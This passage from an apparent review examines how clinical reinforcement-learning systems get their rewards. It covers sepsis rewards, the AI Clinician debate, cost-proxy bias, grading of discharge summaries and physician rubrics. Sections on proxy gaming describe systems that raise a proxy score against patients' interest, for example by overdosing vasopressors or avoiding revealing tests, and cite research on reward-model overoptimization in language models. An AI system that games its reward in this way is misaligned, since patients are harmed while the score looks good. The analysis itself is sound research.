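Islam's later method, CCHAL, makes comparisons somewhat fairer by separating patients who were at high risk of shock before treatment from those who weren't. Within each group, it finds patients in similar conditions and compares the treatments of those who avoided shock with the treatments of those who didn't. Where the treatments differ sharply, it treats the decision as critical and gives it more weight. It also estimates how much each decision contributed to the result of the stay. It then learns a reward that gives stays without shock higher totals than stays with it. CCHAL predicted clinicians' treatments better than all seven rival methods at Christiana Care and the Mayo Clinic. On MIMIC, it beat the strongest rival on two of four measures and did not differ significantly from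 it on the other two.

Islam sees a further benefit in concentrating on critical decisions, because a method that gives little weight to routine ones should be less likely to copy unnecessary care. Physicians estimate that about a fifth of medical care in the United States is unnecessary. Islam notes that testing for this benefit would require records with unnecessary treatments labelled.

When clinicians share an error, however, successful and unsuccessful stays contain the same treatment. If nearly every clinician withholds a useful drug, most patients will have gone without it, whether or not they go into shock. CCHAL will then class the decision as routine and learn little from it. This is better than entrenching the error, as pruning does, but it doesn't correct the error, because outcomes can reveal a mistake only if enough clinicians have avoided it.

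The definition of shock is also a problem, because it makes the outcome used to judge clinicians' decisions depend partly on those decisions. In Islam's records, a patient counts as having had septic shock if blood pressure stayed low or clinicians gave any vasopressor, provided that the hospital's diagnosis codes agreed. A clinician who prevents a longer spell of low blood pressure by giving a vasopressor early can therefore cause the stay to be counted as a failure.

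The dissertation includes one live test, in a university course on probability. Students chose how to work through each problem, and a simpler apprenticeship-learning policy intervened only when their choice differed from the one it recommended. They learned more than students who used a version of the program that didn't adapt to them. Unlike the hospital studies, which measured agreement with past treatment, this test measured outcomes for people who received the recommendations.

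## Rewards defined by patient outcomes

Islam, like Perera and colleagues, used patients' results to decide which of the clinicians' decisions to trust. A designer can instead leave out clinicians' goals and base the reward on patient outcomes, such as survival. If such a reward leads to better care than one inferred from clinicians, the argument for steering treatment by inferred rewards fails, however good the inference is.

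### Three rewards for sepsis

Sepsis is a standard test case for these rewards, and the task hardly varies between studies. Every four hours or so, the system chooses one of five dose levels for intravenous fluid and one of five for vasopressor, which makes 25 combinations. Studies use different rewards for this task, and *Learning Preference-Based Objectives from Clinical Narratives for Dynamic Sepsis Treatment* sets out three common versions.

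The simplest counts only survival:

reward = 0 at every step before the last, then +R if the patient survives or −R if the patient dies

The reward for survival is +R, where R is any positive number. Some studies count deaths in hospital and others count deaths within 90 days. Either way, a patient who walks out of the hospital after a week gets the same reward as one who leaves on dialysis after two months. There is also only one reward per stay, which provides little information about which of a dozen or more decisions helped.

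To provide more frequent guidance, Raghu, Komorowski and colleagues (2017), in *Deep Reinforcement Learning for Sepsis Treatment*, scored every step by changes in organ failure and lactate. They measured organ failure with the Sequential Organ Failure Assessment (SOFA), which rates the lungs, blood clotting, liver, circulation, brain and kidneys from 0 to 4 each, for a total between 0 and 24. Higher is worse. Their reward at each step before the last is

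reward = −0.025 (only if SOFA is above zero and unchanged) − 0.125 × (rise in SOFA) − 2 × tanh(rise in lactate)

The tanh function maps any number to a value between −1 and 1, so lactate can add or subtract at most 2 points at each step. The final reward is +15 for survival and −15 for death. Raghu and colleagues chose the coefficients so that the intermediate rewards would not outweigh survival, but the balance between the two measurements is strange. A one-unit rise in lactate lowers the reward by about 1.5 points, as much as a 12-point rise in SOFA, which is half the scale.

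SOFA also partly measures treatment. Its circulation score rises with the dose of vasopressor, so starting the drug can worsen a patient's score even when it helps the patient.

The third reward uses the National Early Warning Score 2 (NEWS2), which British hospitals use to spot patients who are deteriorating. It adds up points for abnormal breathing rate, oxygen saturation, blood pressure, pulse, temperature and consciousness, and for needing extra oxygen. The reward is

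reward = −(NEWS2 on a scale from 0 to 1) + survival reward at the last step

NEWS2 contains no laboratory results, so it doesn't reflect kidney failure until the patient's vital signs change. If the survival term is too small, the reward can also rank an early death above survival. Suppose one patient receives a penalty of 0.5 at each of 18 steps and lives, while another receives a penalty of 0.9 at each of two steps and dies. Before the survival term is added, the first patient's total is −9 and the second's is −1.8.

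*TECM* (2025) adds that patients with sepsis differ too much for SOFA and an earlier version of the warning score to be reliable guides to new treatments. Researchers still use SOFA. *A Unified Benchmark for Dynamic Medical Treatment Reinforcement Learning* (2026) builds its sepsis reward from SOFA, on the grounds that clinicians can interpret it and that it suits a sequence of decisions better than a single final result does.

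### How a proxy comes apart from the good

All three rewards are proxies, measurable quantities that stand in for the real goal. Proxy gaming means raising the proxy, intentionally or not, in ways that don't serve that goal or that work against it. *Guidelines for reinforcement learning in healthcare* (Gottesman, Johansson and colleagues, 2019) gives the example of a system that is rewarded only for meeting blood-pressure targets and so may give harmful doses of vasopressors.

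In an invented version of that example, each unit of the drug adds 4 points to a blood-pressure score, while its harm to the patient grows with the square of the dose.

| Dose | Blood-pressure score | Net benefit to the patient | Gap |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 4 | 3 | 1 |
| 2 | 8 | 4 | 4 |
| 3 | 12 | 3 | 9 |
| 4 | 16 | 0 | 16 |

Selecting treatments on the score alone causes problems when the score and the benefit stop rising together. They rise together between doses 1 and 2, but above 2 blood pressure keeps improving while the patient does worse. This gap grows as the system optimises the score more strongly. A system limited to doses 1 and 2 picks 2, the best dose for the patient, while a system that can choose any dose picks 4, where the drug has no net benefit. A proxy can therefore look excellent across the range of current practice and fail as soon as a system recommends treatments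 outside that range.

The lactate term in Raghu and colleagues' reward has a flaw of this kind. Suppose a patient's lactate jumps by 4 units in one step and then falls by 1 unit in each of the next four. The jump subtracts only 2 points, because tanh caps it, while the four falls add about 1.5 points each, or about 6.1 in total. Lactate is back at its starting level, but the reward is about 4 points higher than if lactate had never moved. Riachi and colleagues explain that intermediate rewards are sure to leave the best policy unchanged only if they cancel over a stay. The extra terms in Cao and colleagues' formula cancel in this way, but Raghu and colleagues' reward does not have that form.

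A system with more control over care would have more ways to raise its score. Riachi and colleagues imagine one that also chooses which tests to order and avoids regular blood tests because they might reveal a worsening infection. They also describe a real study of test ordering whose reward penalised rises in SOFA, although ordering a test does not change how well a patient's organs work. Clinicians test the sickest patients most often, so the records made frequent testing look harmful.

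One of Raghu's systems, trained with a SOFA-based reward, recommended lighter treatment for the most severely ill patients. Riachi and colleagues relay the explanation from *Evaluating Reinforcement Learning Algorithms in Observational Health Settings* (2018). The reward penalised these patients' high SOFA scores. Clinicians always treat severe sepsis aggressively, so the records contained no evidence that leaving these patients untreated would be worse.

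People respond to proxies in much the same way. In the early 1990s, New York and Pennsylvania began to publish death rates for heart bypass surgery. Dranove, Kessler and colleagues (2003), in *Is More Information Better?*, compared elderly patients in those states with patients elsewhere and found that surgeons and hospitals had started choosing healthier patients for surgery. Patients also got better at finding suitable hospitals, but on balance costs rose and health outcomes got worse, particularly for the sickest. Survival after surgery is about as direct an outcome as medicine has, but hospitals could still improve their published death rates by choosing whom to operate on.

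### Inferred rewards are proxies too

Clinicians know better than to keep raising the dose, but a reward inferred from their choices reflects that knowledge only if it scores the relevant outcomes and the records include choices where that knowledge mattered. Suppose a ward stocks only doses 1 and 2 of the drug in the table, and clinicians usually choose 2. A reward for higher blood pressure explains their behaviour well. If the ward then acquires a stronger preparation, a system using the same reward would recommend dose 4.

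Some evidence of this comes from sepsis. In *Towards more efficient and robust evaluation of sepsis treatment*, Yu and Huang (2023) used the records of 14,012 patients from MIMIC-III. They built rewards as weighted sums of changes in a few measurements, set the weights with IRL, and computed a policy from each reward. The table gives their estimates of mortality under each policy, with margins of about half a percentage point. Quick SOFA is a short bedside version of SOFA.

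| What the reward measures | Estimated deaths |
|---|---|
| Blood pressure, lactate | 17.2% |
| Blood oxygen, clotting time | 14.7% |
| SOFA, quick SOFA | 14.5% |
| SOFA, quick SOFA, blood pressure, lactate | 14.1% |
| SOFA, quick SOFA, blood oxygen, clotting time | 13.9% |
| All of the above | 12.2% |
| Blood pressure, lactate, blood oxygen, clotting time | 11.3% |
| (Clinicians' own care) | 14.5% |

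Intensive-care doctors watch blood pressure and lactate in septic shock, but the policy that optimized for these two measurements did worse than the doctors by this estimate, probably because doctors watch other things as well. Adding measurements did not always help, since the reward with all six came second. The best result relied on patient outcomes as well as inference. Yu and Huang chose two of the four measurements in that reward, blood oxygen and clotting time, because a separate model had found them to be the strongest predictors of death.

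Research on language models has traced the whole curve. Gao, Schulman and Hilton (2022), in *Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization*, let one large model stand in for people's true preferences, trained smaller reward models on its judgements, and then optimised text against the smaller models. The learned score kept rising, while the true score rose at first and then fell. For one of their two methods, the true score followed the formula

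true score = d × (α − βd)

where d measures how far the optimised system has moved from the original one, and α and β are constants. With α = 4 and β = 1, this gives the benefit column in the dose table.

The shape of that curve matters more than the exact numbers for the claim that pursuing an inferred reward more consistently than clinicians do would improve care. A little more consistency probably helps, but a lot more may not. The treatment records don't show where the turning point is, because clinicians have rarely gone past it.

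### The AI Clinician

The best-known system with a reward defined by patient outcomes is the AI Clinician, which Komorowski, Celi and colleagues (2018) introduced in *The Artificial Intelligence Clinician learns optimal treatment strategies for sepsis*. They used 17,083 admissions from MIMIC-III, sorted patients' conditions into 750 states, and set the reward at 100 for survival at 90 days and −100 for death. They excluded patients if doctors had apparently withdrawn treatment, because those doctors were no longer trying to prolong life. The exclusion was sensible, but it shows that survival is not always the goal of care.

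The researchers built 500 versions of the AI Clinician's policy from different samples of the data and kept the one with the best worst-case estimate. Choosing the best of 500 noisy estimates selects partly for luck, so they then tested that version on 79,073 admissions from 128 other hospitals, using death in hospital as the outcome. The clinicians' care scored 56.9 and the policy scored 84.5.

Without the discount on later rewards, the score would be 100 times the share of patients who live minus 100 times the share who die. The two scores would correspond to death rates of about 22% and 8%. This conversion is rough (the actual rate in those hospitals was 16.4%), but it shows the approximate size of the claimed benefit. Komorowski and colleagues noted that 10 to 15 years of attempts to develop new treatments that reduce sepsis deaths had all failed. It would be remarkable if better doses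 of two old treatments could prevent more than half of those deaths.

The researchers' second piece of evidence was that deaths were lowest among patients whose doctors happened to give the recommended doses, and rose as the doses moved further away. This evidence is weaker than it sounds because most of the matching vasopressor doses were zero, and patients who don't need the drug are healthier to begin with. The vasopressor dose matched the recommendation 58% of the time, but patients were on vasopressors only 17% of the time, so at least 41 of those 58 percentage points must come from periods when the patient received none.

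Imperial College London's *AI doctor could boost chance of survival for sepsis patients* announced the system to the public. *AI Clinician can aid doctors in treating sepsis patients* reported that the team planned to try it in British hospitals and commercialise it.

### The critics and the reply

Gottesman and colleagues published their guidelines a few months later. Three of the seven had also worked on the AI Clinician, so the guidelines were partly self-criticism. They warned that very ill patients may get fluids earlier and still die more often, which can make early fluids look harmful. They also asked how much data an evaluation uses. The usual method weights each patient's stay by how closely the clinicians' decisions match the new policy's. If the two have an 80% chance of agreeing on each decision, independently of the others, they will agree on all 18 decisions over three days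 in only 1.8% of stays. In a group of 3,855 patients, that would leave about 70. Gottesman and colleagues found that the evaluation of one sepsis policy in a group of that size effectively rested on a few dozen patients.

Jeter, Josef and colleagues (2019) made a harsher critique in *Does the "Artificial Intelligence Clinician" learn optimal treatment strategies for sepsis*. They noticed that in most of the 500 versions, a policy of giving no drugs scored higher than the clinicians. Nobody believes that septic patients do best untreated, so they suspected that the evaluation was flawed. When a patient dies after receiving high doses, the death counts fully against the clinicians but hardly counts against a policy that would have treated the patient differently, whether or not the alternative would have helped. A policy can therefore score well by disagreeing with doctors about the hardest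 cases.

Jeter and colleagues also tried to reproduce the system. In one patient, blood pressure stayed below the recommended minimum of 65 for hours while their version recommended no treatment. They blamed this partly on the reward, which scored survival but not restoring blood pressure along the way. They used one-hour steps and objected to the original system's four-hour steps. If a patient's pressure collapses and a vasopressor restores it within the same four hours, the summary of that step can show normal pressure and a dose of the drug, and the system may learn to recommend the drug for patients with normal pressure.

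Komorowski, Celi and colleagues (2019) replied in *Understanding the Artificial Intelligence Clinician and optimal treatment strategies for sepsis*. They pointed out that the attempted reproduction used a different model and only 5,366 patients, all of whom had received both treatments. They also argued that a single patient's chart proved little, especially when the doctors themselves had tolerated a blood pressure of about 50 for more than ten hours. These objections seem fair, and they mean that Jeter and colleagues did not show that the original system would leave low blood pressure untreated.

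Komorowski and colleagues' reply on the no-drug policy is less satisfying. They explained that this policy is evaluated only on patients who received no drugs, who are the healthiest. They added that the same bias could not explain the AI Clinician's score, because it recommends vasopressors more often than doctors do (30% of the time in the test hospitals). This accounts for the no-drug policy's high score, but it also means that the method can rank a dangerous policy above the clinicians. A policy that gives more drugs may also be evaluated on patients who are unrepresentative in a different way.

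They also stressed that the system could choose only among treatments that clinicians gave fairly often. But by their count, at most 5% of clinicians had given the recommended treatment in 237 of the 750 states, nearly a third, which is little evidence on which to base advice.

Komorowski and colleagues had the stronger argument about the reward itself. They chose 90-day survival because it matters to patients, and they cited trials in which treatments that improved blood pressure, urine output or oxygen levels were associated with worse survival. They wrote that experienced doctors often remind junior colleagues that making the numbers look good may not be best for the patient. Even the blood pressure target of 65 mmHg was uncertain. In the 65 Trial, which was still running at the time, slightly fewer older patients died within 90 days when doctors allowed lower pressures (41.0% against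 43.8%), but the difference was not statistically significant.

### What later studies found

Komorowski and colleagues had always said that the AI Clinician needed prospective testing, and much of the later work examined its safety and its effect on doctors. In *Assuring the safety of AI-based clinical decision support systems*, Festor, Jia and colleagues (2022) worked with clinical experts to define four hazards in sepsis treatment. On past records, the AI Clinician made fewer hazardous decisions than doctors for three of the four hazards, with no significant difference for the fourth.

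In *Quantifying the impact of AI recommendations with explanations on prescription decision making* (2023), the AI Clinician's suggestions changed the doses that intensive-care doctors prescribed for patients shown on a computer. This influence makes the quality of the advice more important, but the experiment did not measure whether the advice benefits patients.

*Safety of human-AI cooperative decision-making within intensive care* (2025) put doctors in a simulated ward and gave them both safe and unsafe advice. The paper acknowledges that nobody knows the correct treatment in sepsis, so the researchers designed unsafe advice that most clinicians would consider inappropriate and had a panel of intensivists check it. This is a reasonable way to catch gross errors, but it would also class a treatment as unsafe if it were better than common practice and most doctors didn't yet know that.

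No published trial appears to have tested whether patients live longer when their doctors follow the AI Clinician. In 2026, *Artificial Intelligence to Facilitate SEP-1 Measure Compliance and Fluid Management in Sepsis* still advised treating the output of most such systems as hypotheses and called for prospective evaluation before anyone uses the systems to guide treatment.

The large CLOVERS trial, included in the systematic review *Early Vasopressor Initiation Before Complete Fluid Resuscitation in Adults With Septic Shock* (2026), tested the general direction of the AI Clinician's advice, which was to give less fluid and more vasopressor. The 1,563 patients received one to three litres of fluid before the researchers randomly assigned them to a strategy. Of those given less fluid and earlier vasopressors, 14.0% died within 90 days, before returning home, compared with 14.9% of those given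 more fluid, a difference well within chance. This suggests that the AI Clinician's estimated benefit did not come from a simple improvement that doctors had overlooked, though it doesn't refute the AI Clinician, which tailors its doses to the patient.

### Changing only the reward

The choice of reward seems to affect the recommended treatment a lot, so it matters whether rewards are inferred from clinicians or defined by patient outcomes. *Is deep reinforcement learning ready for practical applications in healthcare* (2020) started from a sepsis system much like Raghu and colleagues' and varied one design choice at a time, including the reward, the length of the time step and the random numbers used to start training. Each could change the learned policy substantially. Because even the random numbers could do this, there is reason not to read too much into any single policy, whatever its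 reward.

Luo, Pan and colleagues (2024), in *Position*, ran more than 17,000 evaluation experiments on sepsis records. They found that the ranking of methods depended on the reward and on how they estimated results, and that under some combinations of the two, random treatment choices scored better than the trained systems.

The clearest demonstration is *Reinforcement learning for intensive care medicine* (Roggeveen, el Hassouni and colleagues, 2024), which used records from 1,118 intensive-care admissions in the Netherlands to train policies for ventilator settings in Covid-19. One part of the reward scored changes in how well the lungs exchanged gases, and the other scored survival, length of stay and where the patient went after discharge. Since nobody knows the right balance between the two, the researchers trained policies under six weightings, from 0.25 to 8. Of the 138,240 policies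 they produced, 17,182 performed well on the first evaluation. When they scored each of these under the weightings it had not been trained on, 44% were suboptimal.

Testing a policy under all six weightings is useful because it doesn't require anyone to know the right weights. A policy that does well under all six is a safer choice than one that depends on a particular balance. The test can't detect a fault that all six versions share, though, such as a measurement that doesn't track health.

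*Learning Preference-Based Objectives from Clinical Narratives for Dynamic Sepsis Treatment* used the same learning method to train policies on each of the three sepsis rewards and on a fourth learned from discharge summaries. Agreement with the survival policy and agreement with the SOFA-lactate policy were almost equally associated with lower mortality. The policies differed more in how much treatment they recommended, and those trained on outcome-based rewards used more fluids and vasopressors than the one trained on the fourth reward. A reward that does not count the burden of treatment gives a system no incentive to reduce it.

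Festor and colleagues retrained the AI Clinician with added penalties for the hazards that the experts had identified. It then made fewer hazardous decisions, with no loss in estimated performance. The new reward combined survival with clinicians' explicit judgements about what to avoid, so it was no longer defined purely by outcomes.

### When the recorded outcome is not the illness

Unlike the outcomes discussed so far, many recorded outcomes describe what the health system did rather than the patient's condition. In *Dissecting racial bias in an algorithm used to manage the health of populations*, Obermeyer, Powers and colleagues (2019) studied a commercial algorithm that American health systems used to choose patients for programmes offering extra help. The algorithm scored patients by the predicted cost of their care, on the assumption that sicker people cost more.

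The algorithm predicted cost about equally well for Black and White patients. But care for Black patients cost about $1,800 a year less than care for White patients with the same number of chronic illnesses, in part because Black patients had less access to care. Black patients were therefore sicker than White patients with the same score. At the threshold for automatic enrollment, they had 26.3% more chronic illnesses (4.8 compared with 3.8). Removing this gap would have raised the share of Black patients among those selected from 17.7% to 46.5%. When the researchers worked with the manufacturer to predict a combination of cost and health instead, their measure of the bias fell by 84%.

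Predicting cost more accurately would not have helped, because cost was the wrong target. Inferring a reward from clinicians would not have been a safe alternative either, because if doctors and hospitals provide less care to Black patients, their treatment decisions contain the same inequality as their bills.

Diagnoses have a similar weakness. Mullainathan and Obermeyer (2017), in *Does Machine Learning Automate Moral Hazard and Error?*, warn that measurement errors in health data can lead algorithms to reproduce and even magnify human mistakes. In their example, a model predicts which emergency patients will have a stroke in the following days. The strongest predictors included a previous stroke and heart disease, as expected, but also an accidental injury, a benign breast finding, a colon cancer screening and sinusitis. The last four are signs that a person goes to the doctor, not plausible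 causes of stroke. The records count a stroke only if the patient sought care, a doctor ordered the right test and someone entered the diagnosis, so the model was partly predicting who uses health care.

In the emergency departments described earlier, doctors did not test many of the patients at high risk of a heart attack. A reward that penalised each diagnosed blockage would make this look like good care, because an untested patient has no diagnosis. Mullainathan and Obermeyer's later study avoided this problem by also counting deaths and dangerous heart rhythms, which can be detected even in patients who were never tested for a blockage.

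### When outcomes overturn common practice

Rewards defined by patient outcomes can show that a common practice is mistaken, which imitating clinicians can't do. They have this advantage over inferred rewards even though they can go wrong in many ways.

Doctors used to ventilate patients with acute respiratory distress syndrome, a severe lung injury, with large breaths of 10 to 15 millilitres per kilogram of body weight, which kept the blood well supplied with oxygen. In 2000, the Acute Respiratory Distress Syndrome Network published *Ventilation with Lower Tidal Volumes as Compared with Traditional Tidal Volumes*, a trial that randomly assigned 861 patients to breaths of 12 or 6 millilitres per kilogram. Patients on small breaths had worse oxygen levels in the first days, but fewer of them died (31.0%, compared with 39.8% of those on large breaths). Komorowski and colleagues cited this trial,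 among others, in defence of rewarding survival.

A reward inferred from doctors in the 1990s would have favoured large breaths and good oxygen levels. A system that maximised it would have given the harmful large breaths more consistently than the doctors did. This is a serious objection to the claim that no available alternative beats an inferred reward. When a good trial has measured patient outcomes, its result should override the goal inferred from treatment records.

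The same trial also gives reason for caution about outcome-defined rewards. A reward based partly on oxygen levels, like Roggeveen and colleagues', would also have favoured large breaths unless its survival term was strong enough to outweigh the oxygen score. Even a system rewarded only for survival might have missed the mistake if it had learned from hospital records, because few patients received small breaths and those who did may have differed from the rest in unrecorded ways. The trial could settle the question because it randomly assigned small breaths to hundreds of patients whose doctors would otherwise have given them large ones.

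## Learning from what clinicians judge rather than what they do

The trial of small breaths settled one question about one illness, and nobody can run a trial for every treatment decision. For the rest, designers who need clinicians' knowledge can ask for it as well as extract it from treatment records. Economists call preferences inferred from someone's choices *revealed preferences*, and those the person expresses in an answer, a rating or a comment *stated preferences*. IRL uses revealed preferences, but a reward can also come from stated ones, such as what clinicians write about a patient's recovery or how they mark a computer's advice.

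### Which errors a judgement avoids

A doctor who judges a case on paper has time to think and no lawsuit to fear, so her judgement should contain fewer slips and less self-protection than her treatment decisions. She may also read notes that the dataset leaves out. Researchers can also ask her about situations that are rare in the records, such as a dose that her ward doesn't stock.

Stated preferences have their own weaknesses. People who answer a question don't have to live with the result, and their answers depend on how the question is worded, as they did in the lung cancer experiment. Doctors also leave out goals that seem obvious to them, such as keeping the dose of a vasopressor low.

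Asking clinicians to value outcomes rather than choose treatments can keep their false beliefs about treatments out of their answers. The clinician described earlier believes that a drug adds 10 percentage points to a patient's chance of survival, when the true gain is 2. If researchers show her cases and ask whether to give the drug, she will repeat her mistake. If they instead ask how much burden from side effects a 10-point gain is worth, without naming a drug, she will answer one unit, which is correct by her own values. A system could apply that rate to the true gain and recommend the drug only when the burden is below 0.2 units.

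### Grading discharge summaries

When a hospital stay ends, a doctor writes a discharge summary, which often describes how well the patient responded to treatment and recovered. In *Learning Preference-Based Objectives from Clinical Narratives for Dynamic Sepsis Treatment*, Tan, Chan and colleagues used these summaries to build the sepsis reward that led to lighter treatment than the other rewards it was compared with. The study covers 25,370 intensive-care stays from MIMIC-IV. A language model first read each summary and graded the stay from 1 to 5.

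| Grade | Meaning |
|---|---|
| 1 | Died suddenly or early, perhaps avoidably |
| 2 | Died after a long or largely irreversible decline |
| 3 | Survived with severe lasting harm, or close to death |
| 4 | Survived and partly recovered |
| 5 | Survived and recovered well |

The model also rated, from 0 to 1, how much each summary revealed about sepsis treatment. For example, a man who briefly needed a vasopressor and went home with two new stents in his heart arteries received a grade of 4 and a relevance score of 0.82.

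The researchers then paired stays that had different grades and trained a reward function to give the better stay the higher total. They used the Bradley-Terry model, a standard formula for turning comparisons into scores:

P(stay i is better than stay j) = exp(Rᵢ) / (exp(Rᵢ) + exp(Rⱼ))

Here Rᵢ is the sum of the rewards at every four-hour step of stay i. If the two totals are 3 and 2, the formula gives the first stay a 73% chance of being the better one. This is the same noisy-choice rule, applied to whole stays instead of treatments. Training adjusts the reward until the formula gives a high probability to the better-graded stay in most pairs. Each grade covers a whole stay, so training has to divide the credit or blame among the steps, using 48 measurements and the doses of fluid and vasopressor.

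Some pairs count for more than others:

weight = difference in grade × relevance of stay i × relevance of stay j

With relevance scores of 0.9 and 0.8, a pair graded 5 and 1 has a weight of 2.88, while a pair graded 5 and 4 has a weight of 0.72. Tan and colleagues also required a larger gap in total reward when the grades were further apart. Both choices treat the grades as evenly spaced, so the difference between two kinds of death counts as much as the difference between a partial recovery and a good one.

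Finally, the researchers used offline learning to compute a policy from the reward, with a method that lowers the estimated value of treatments that are rare in the records.

### What the grades measure

Three clinicians checked the language model's grades by independently grading 150 of the summaries. The researchers measured agreement with a score that penalises larger differences more heavily, where 1 is perfect agreement and 0 is the level expected by chance. Agreement was 0.910 between the model and the clinicians and 0.917 among the clinicians. Grades matched exactly about 72% and 74% of the time, respectively.

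All three clinicians co-wrote the paper, and they applied the same scale as the model. The check shows that the model can use the scale about as consistently as a doctor, but not that doctors would have ranked the stays this way without it. Some of the agreement is also easy to achieve, since a summary normally makes clear whether the patient died.

The researchers wrote the scale, which contains the important value judgements. Every survivor ranks above everyone who died. A long, inevitable decline ranks above a sudden death, although some patients would prefer the reverse. A patient who leaves for hospice care will usually get a 3, even if the patient wanted comfort care. The doctors who wrote the summaries never graded anything, so the result is closer to an outcome-defined reward with finer categories than to a record of clinicians' own preferences.

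Doctors write the summary after they know how the stay ended, and a death can make a reasonable decision look poor. The summary also covers the whole stay, whereas the reward covers at most 72 hours around the diagnosis of sepsis. If a patient recovers well from sepsis and has a disabling stroke a week later, the low grade counts against the early treatment. The relevance scores should reduce this effect, but clinicians agreed less about relevance (0.684 on the same measure).

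### Does the reward track recovery?

Tan and colleagues compared the totals under each reward with patients' outcomes. The table gives rank correlations (from −1 to 1) for the new reward and for one that counts only survival.

| Outcome | Reward from summaries | Survival-only reward |
|---|---|---|
| Days without organ support | 0.48 | 0.38 |
| Death in hospital | −0.57 | −0.64 |
| Discharge destination (home ranks highest) | 0.59 | 0.41 |
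| Vasopressor use | −0.30 | −0.15 |

The first outcome is the number of days, out of the first seven, on which a patient was alive and needed no vasopressor, ventilator or dialysis. When the researchers shuffled the grades among patients and retrained the reward, the correlations nearly vanished, so the grades carry information. A version of the reward that used fewer measurements also correlated with outcomes in 4,404 patients in Amsterdam, at 0.74 with days without organ support and −0.69 with death.

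The correlation of −0.57 is better than it looks. The survival-only reward includes the death itself, while the new reward uses only measurements and doses. About 15% of the patients died. At that rate, a score that ranked every patient who died below every survivor would have a correlation of only about −0.62 if it gave each patient a different value (ties allow a slightly stronger one).

The new reward's lead on organ support is harder to interpret. Some of the correlation may come from overlap, because the reward's inputs include the vasopressor dose and whether the patient is on a ventilator, and this outcome counts both treatments, along with a third. Frequent feedback doesn't explain the lead, because the rewards based on SOFA and NEWS2 also score every step and did worse (0.30 and 0.22).

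The policy results are also associations. The researchers measured how far doctors' doses were from each policy's recommendations and compared patients' outcomes, adjusting for age, severity and other illnesses. A departure of one standard deviation from the new policy was associated with 0.84 fewer days without organ support and 7.8 more hours before shock resolved. For the survival-only policy, the figures were 0.62 days and 5.1 hours.

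The same calculation for a policy that picked doses at random gave a result in the opposite direction. Patients whose doctors departed further from the random doses had 0.21 more days without organ support and came out of shock 4.2 hours sooner. The paper calls the random policy's associations weak or inconsistent, which understates the second figure. Random doses reflect no medical knowledge, so the association must reflect which patients received which doses. Patients who need little treatment receive doses far from the average random dose and close to those of any policy that recommends little. The new policy recommends lighter treatment, so part of its advantage may come from matching the care that healthier patients receive anyway.

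### Why a clinician rejects advice

When a clinician overrides a system's recommendation, the decision affects a patient but also responds to a specific proposal, so it has something of both kinds of preference. Overrides are common. In *Learning from Disagreement*, Singh, Gupta and colleagues cite a review in which clinicians overrode between 46% and 96% of medication alerts, depending on the study. They argue that a system's response to an override should depend on the clinician's reason for it.

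| Reason | Example | What the system should change |
|---|---|---|
| Context | The patient has mentioned not taking a medicine, and the chart omits it | The information it holds about patients |
| Judgement | An experienced doctor rejects a drug because the patient's potassium is high | The reward |
| Workflow | The clinician agrees but has no time to counsel the patient today | Nothing |
| Protocol | The clinic requires a cardiologist's approval | Its record of local rules |
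| Capability | A nurse practitioner has never started this drug | Its estimate of the clinician's skill, and the support it offers |

Only the second of the five is a disagreement about the best treatment for a patient whose condition both sides know, but ordinary inverse reinforcement learning (IRL) would treat all five as evidence about the reward.

Singh and colleagues imagine a system that advises 50 primary-care doctors to prescribe an SGLT2 inhibitor, a drug that lowers the risk of hospital admission for heart failure by about 26%. Thirty-five reject the advice because they lack experience with the drug and doubt their skill. If the system follows the majority, it will stop recommending a sound treatment, a failure the researchers call suppression bias.

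Their remedy is to give capable clinicians more weight. If a clinician prefers treatment a to the recommended treatment r, the model sets the probability of that preference at

P(a preferred to r) = 1 / (1 + exp(−β(κ) × [R(a) − R(r)])), where β(κ) = β₀ + β₁κ

Here κ is the clinician's estimated capability in that area of medicine, from 0 to 1. The formula is the Bradley-Terry model with one change, which is that capable clinicians' choices count as less noisy. (The reward R also depends on the patient's condition and the clinic's payment contract.)

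A simplified version treats β(κ) as the weight of each doctor's vote, which depends on two constants, β₀ and β₁, that someone has to choose. Suppose the 35 doctors who reject the advice have a κ of 0.2, the other 15 accept it and have a κ of 0.9, and β₁ is 1. If β₀ is 0.1, the rejections add up to 10.5 and the acceptances to 15, so the system keeps recommending the drug. If β₀ is 0.5, the totals are 24.5 and 21, so the system stops recommending it.

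The capability estimates matter even more. The system first estimates clinicians' capability from their credentials and years of experience. It then rates them by how well the current reward predicts their decisions, updates the reward using those ratings, and repeats. A clinician who rightly disagrees with a mistaken early reward will look incapable and lose influence, much as pruning discarded the correct minority. Singh and colleagues recognise this circularity and propose testing the finished reward against patients' outcomes, then starting again if the treatments it favours go with worse results. That makes outcomes the final standard, and they accept that the comparison will mislead unless analysts deal with confounding.

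The researchers also list failures that the weighting can't prevent. If the most capable clinicians share a mistaken belief, giving them more weight increases its influence. A clinician who accepts 95% of recommendations without much thought appears to endorse them. And once a system stops making a recommendation, clinicians can no longer accept or override it, so the system can't get the feedback that would show it was wrong to stop. They suggest occasionally presenting neglected recommendations as a check.

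Altitude, a company in the field, developed this framework while running a live system. The framework has not yet been validated, and the case of the 50 doctors is hypothetical. In particular, nobody has yet shown that a system can tell the five reasons apart. Inferring them from patterns of overrides requires distinguishing errors from values, which is a long-standing difficulty. Asking doctors would help, and Singh and colleagues suggest a quick choice of reasons such as "patient preference" or "not comfortable initiating". A hurried doctor may pick whichever is nearest, but even a careless answer provides a kind of evidence that treatment records don't contain.

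### Marking answers against physicians' criteria

Physicians can also write down in advance what a good answer should contain. OpenAI had physicians do this for HealthBench (2025), a test of how language models respond to health questions. *ClinConsensus* (2026), which introduces a similar test for medical practice in China, reports that 262 physicians wrote 48,562 criteria for HealthBench's 5,000 conversations, a median of 11 per conversation. A criterion might award points for telling someone with chest pain to call an ambulance, or subtract points for suggesting a dangerous dose. A language model, GPT-4.1, then checks which criteria an answer meets.

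Researchers call such a list a rubric. One advantage over an inferred reward or a single overall grade is that anyone can read a criterion worth 8 points and argue that it should be worth 3. Rubrics began as tests, but some developers now use them as rewards. *A rubric-based controlled comparison of frontier language models* (2026) describes research in which models trained on weighted criteria scored substantially higher on HealthBench than models trained on simple rating scales.

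Physicians also seem able to recognise better answers than they write. In OpenAI's *Improving health intelligence in ChatGPT* (2026), physicians answered typical health questions with unlimited time and internet access but no AI. A separate panel of physicians reviewed 3,500 responses and rated GPT-5.5 Instant's answers higher than the physicians' answers. On HealthBench Professional, a harder test made up of clinicians' own questions, physicians' answers scored 43.7 and a version of ChatGPT for clinicians scored 59.0, according to The Decoder's *OpenAI says its new ChatGPT for Clinicians outperforms doctors on clinical tasks*.

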